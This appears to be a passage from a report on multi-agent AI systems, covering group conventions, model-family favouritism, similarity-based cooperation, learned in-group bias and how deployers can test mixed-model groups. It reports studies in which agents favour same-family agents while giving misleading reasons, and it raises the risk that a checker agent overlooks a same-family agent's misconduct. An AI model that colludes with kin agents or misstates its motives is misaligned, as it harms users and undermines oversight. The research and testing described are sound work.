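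The likely reason is that an agent's first choice does not show how it will respond to experience. A model may favour neither word when its memory is empty but favour one after a mixture of successes and failures. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, 1,365 different memories are possible. Flint and colleagues recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly.

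The bias here is a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what their group adopts. The results show that a small pilot can mislead. A company that tried GPT-4o with three agents would have seen a roughly 60–40 split, while a group of a thousand would have made the same choice every time. The words had no context, so the results don't show that a large group would treat Black applicants or women worse.

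### Three reasons to favour similar agents

Sharing a model makes agents think alike. It can also change how they treat one another when they know, or believe, that they are alike.

#### Family labels

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) reports how five models treated other agents in seven settings. In one setting, an agent could give up its places in a computing queue so that another agent could work. In another, it could comfort an agent that had received abusive comments on its code. The researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They measured considerate behaviour and do not claim to know what motivated it.

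Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own model families better than other agents, while Grok 4.3 treated fellow Grok agents worse. Averaged across settings, the gap between how a model treated its own family and how it treated others was as large as 13 percentage points. But Claude's favouritism was close to zero in two settings and failed to replicate in a third.

In a purchasing task, the researchers changed the label giving the other agent's model family without changing its actual model. Claude gave resources 51 per cent of the time to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Claude Opus, but only 15 per cent of the time to a Claude Opus agent labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect but the actual model did not, which rules out the explanation that copies of Claude work better together.

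The agents' explanations would not reliably reveal the bias. When Claude gave resources to agents labelled as Claude, it usually called this efficient, and when it withheld them from agents with other labels, it usually said it had to focus on its own task.

The effect may be much weaker in other tasks. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that models judging stories only slightly favoured those written by models in their own family.

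#### Similar decisions

An agent may also cooperate with a similar agent out of self-interest. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, agents in a single-round prisoner's dilemma were told how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent and switched fully to cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when similarity was 80 per cent, then fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

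The study includes a formal model of this reasoning, which one can apply to the points in Affonso's games. Suppose two agents are cooperating and earn 3 points each. If one considers defecting, let b be the probability that the other would make the same change. The defector would earn 1 point if the other also defected and 5 if it did not, so its expected score is

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b

This is at most 3 when b is at least 0.5. Two exact copies (b = 1) should therefore cooperate, and two unrelated agents (b = 0) should defect. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other to make the same choice.

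Cooperation based on similarity was much harder to achieve with more than two players. One reason may be that, under the formula, nine other players would all follow an agent's change only 39 per cent of the time, even if each independently had a 90 per cent chance of doing so.

The agents' written reasoning mostly concerned their own gain, so a model can favour similar agents without caring about them. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. An outsider could exploit this by claiming to be similar, and could exploit Claude's response to family labels in the same way. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that fabricated agreement among peers can also steer a model's answers.

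#### Learned habits

Agents can also learn favouritism by watching one another. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them share points for ten rounds. In the main test, each agent could then keep points or give them to a member of either group.

Without shared history, group names alone typically led agents to give their own group about 2 more points out of 10 than the other group. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the history of earlier rounds widened this gap by another 3.5 to 8 points. The agents treated newcomers the same way, based only on their group name.

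The favouritism nearly disappeared when Chen replaced the real history with one in which groups treated each other equally. An agent that saw its own group favouring the other group did the same. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided points almost equally after the ordinary rounds, but Astra responded strongly to an invented history of polarised groups. A model that seems even-handed in a test may still learn favouritism from the agents around it.

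Chen's groups were not model families, so nobody knows whether agents would learn to favour a family in the same way. If they did, a slight initial preference could grow as agents saw others act on it, and new agents could adopt it from the history.

### Good for the family, bad for outsiders

The same favouritism can look beneficial or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Suppose ten agents, eight running on family A and two on family B, each play one round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma with every other agent.

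| How the agents behave | Each A agent earns | Each B agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone defects | 9 | 9 |
| Agents cooperate only within their family | 23 | 11 |
| A agents cooperate only within their family, B agents with everyone | 31 | 3 |
| Everyone cooperates | 27 | 27 |

When agents cooperate only within their own family, they all score higher than they would if everyone defected. Compared with universal cooperation, each A agent scores 4 points lower and each B agent 16 points lower. The B agents lose more because their family is smaller, so most of their encounters are with outsiders. A B agent that cooperates with everyone scores lowest.

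Favouritism also gives users a reason to join the larger family. If one B user switches to family A and everyone else keeps cooperating only within their family, that user's score rises from 11 to 25, while the remaining B user's score falls to 9. People might therefore abandon a good model because other agents treat it badly, which would strengthen the monoculture.

Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude. The customers may not know that their choice of assistant affects their loan. Cooperation within a family is also undesirable if one agent is supposed to check another, since the checker might overlook the other's misconduct. Using a different family for the checker could reduce this risk, but the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found suggest that the two agents might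 still miss some of the same problems.

### What is known about mixed groups

Mixing models should help most when agents need to catch one another's errors, because a second copy of a model may repeat the first one's mistake. When agents share a model, their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, especially since groups of agents tend to agree more than groups of people do.

There is little direct evidence on whether groups that mix models are fairer than groups that use only one. In *NomicLaw* (2025), Hota and Jokinen had ten open-source models respond to legal dilemmas by proposing rules, justifying them and voting on one another's proposals. Some groups used copies of one model and others mixed several. The study used votes to measure trust and reciprocity, and it examined how agents tried to persuade one another. Agents formed alliances, voted for those who had voted for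 them and sometimes turned against former allies. These results describe how mixed groups make laws but do not show whether those laws treat the affected people more fairly.

Earlier experiments don't settle the question either. Emergence AI published only one run of its mixed town. Madigan and colleagues' income and credit teams all combined different models, so their results can't be compared with those of a team in which three copies of one model discuss the case. A good test would give mixed and same-model groups the same task and prompts, and match the groups on their members' average ability.

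### What mixing costs

Mixing models can pair agents that have incompatible habits, like those of the two GPT-3.5 drivers that followed different countries' rules, or clashing strategies, like those of a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector. When agents mainly need a shared convention, using one model for all of them may well be safer.

When agents in a market run on different models, some people also have less bargaining power than others, as Project Deal showed for those represented by Haiku. One option is to mix models within a panel that makes a joint decision, but give opposing parties in a negotiation equally strong agents.

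Adding models can also lower accuracy. Suppose the best available model is right 90 per cent of the time and three weaker models are each right 80 per cent of the time. If the weaker models' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 89.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the best model. If their errors are positively correlated, as the evidence suggests, the vote will usually do worse. Combining different models helps more when they are about equally accurate.

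Mixing models also makes testing harder. A group of ten agents has only one composition if they all run on the same model, but 286 if there are four models to choose from, and more than a million if it matters which model is in which role. A mixed group also needs retesting more often, because each developer can release an update that changes its model's behaviour.

Finally, variety inside each organisation doesn't guarantee variety across a market. If five lenders all use the same panel of three models, an applicant the panel wrongly rejects will still be rejected by all five.

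### What a deployer can measure before choosing

An organisation can start by testing the candidate models on the same cases with known answers and counting the cases that two models both get wrong. Suppose two lending models each wrongly reject 20 per cent of 500 creditworthy applicants. Both would reject about 20 of the same applicants if their errors were independent, about 40 in the case shown in the third row of the lender table, and 100 if their errors were identical. Pairs of models are much easier to test than larger sets, because five models with independent errors would all reject the same creditworthy applicant only about once in 3,000 cases.

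The organisation can check for favouritism by keeping the other agent's messages the same and changing only the label that names its model family. If the label changes the outcome, the simplest remedy is to hide it. That may not be enough if agents recognise one another's style, so the test is worth repeating with different underlying models and no labels.

The test should also cover several group sizes, including the size the organisation plans to use. City St George's, the London university where Flint works, warns in a summary of the naming experiments that "testing a single group size is not enough". For agents that negotiate, replacing one agent's model at a time would show how much the person that agent represents gains or loses, which the group's total would not show.

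Agents that have interacted do not count as separate observations, so an organisation that runs ten groups of eight agents has ten observations of group behaviour, not eighty. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) make this point in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using groups of eight copies of a Qwen model. After 30 rounds of discussion about a budget, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had not talked.

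Copies that wrote privately for the same number of rounds shifted about three-quarters as much as those that talked to others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the change may therefore come from running for a long time rather than from talking to others. Either way, a test of newly started agents may not predict how they behave after weeks of work.

A lender cannot learn from any of these tests whether its competitors use the same model. A regulator could find out more by sending identical test applications to many lenders and counting how often they all reject the same creditworthy applicant.
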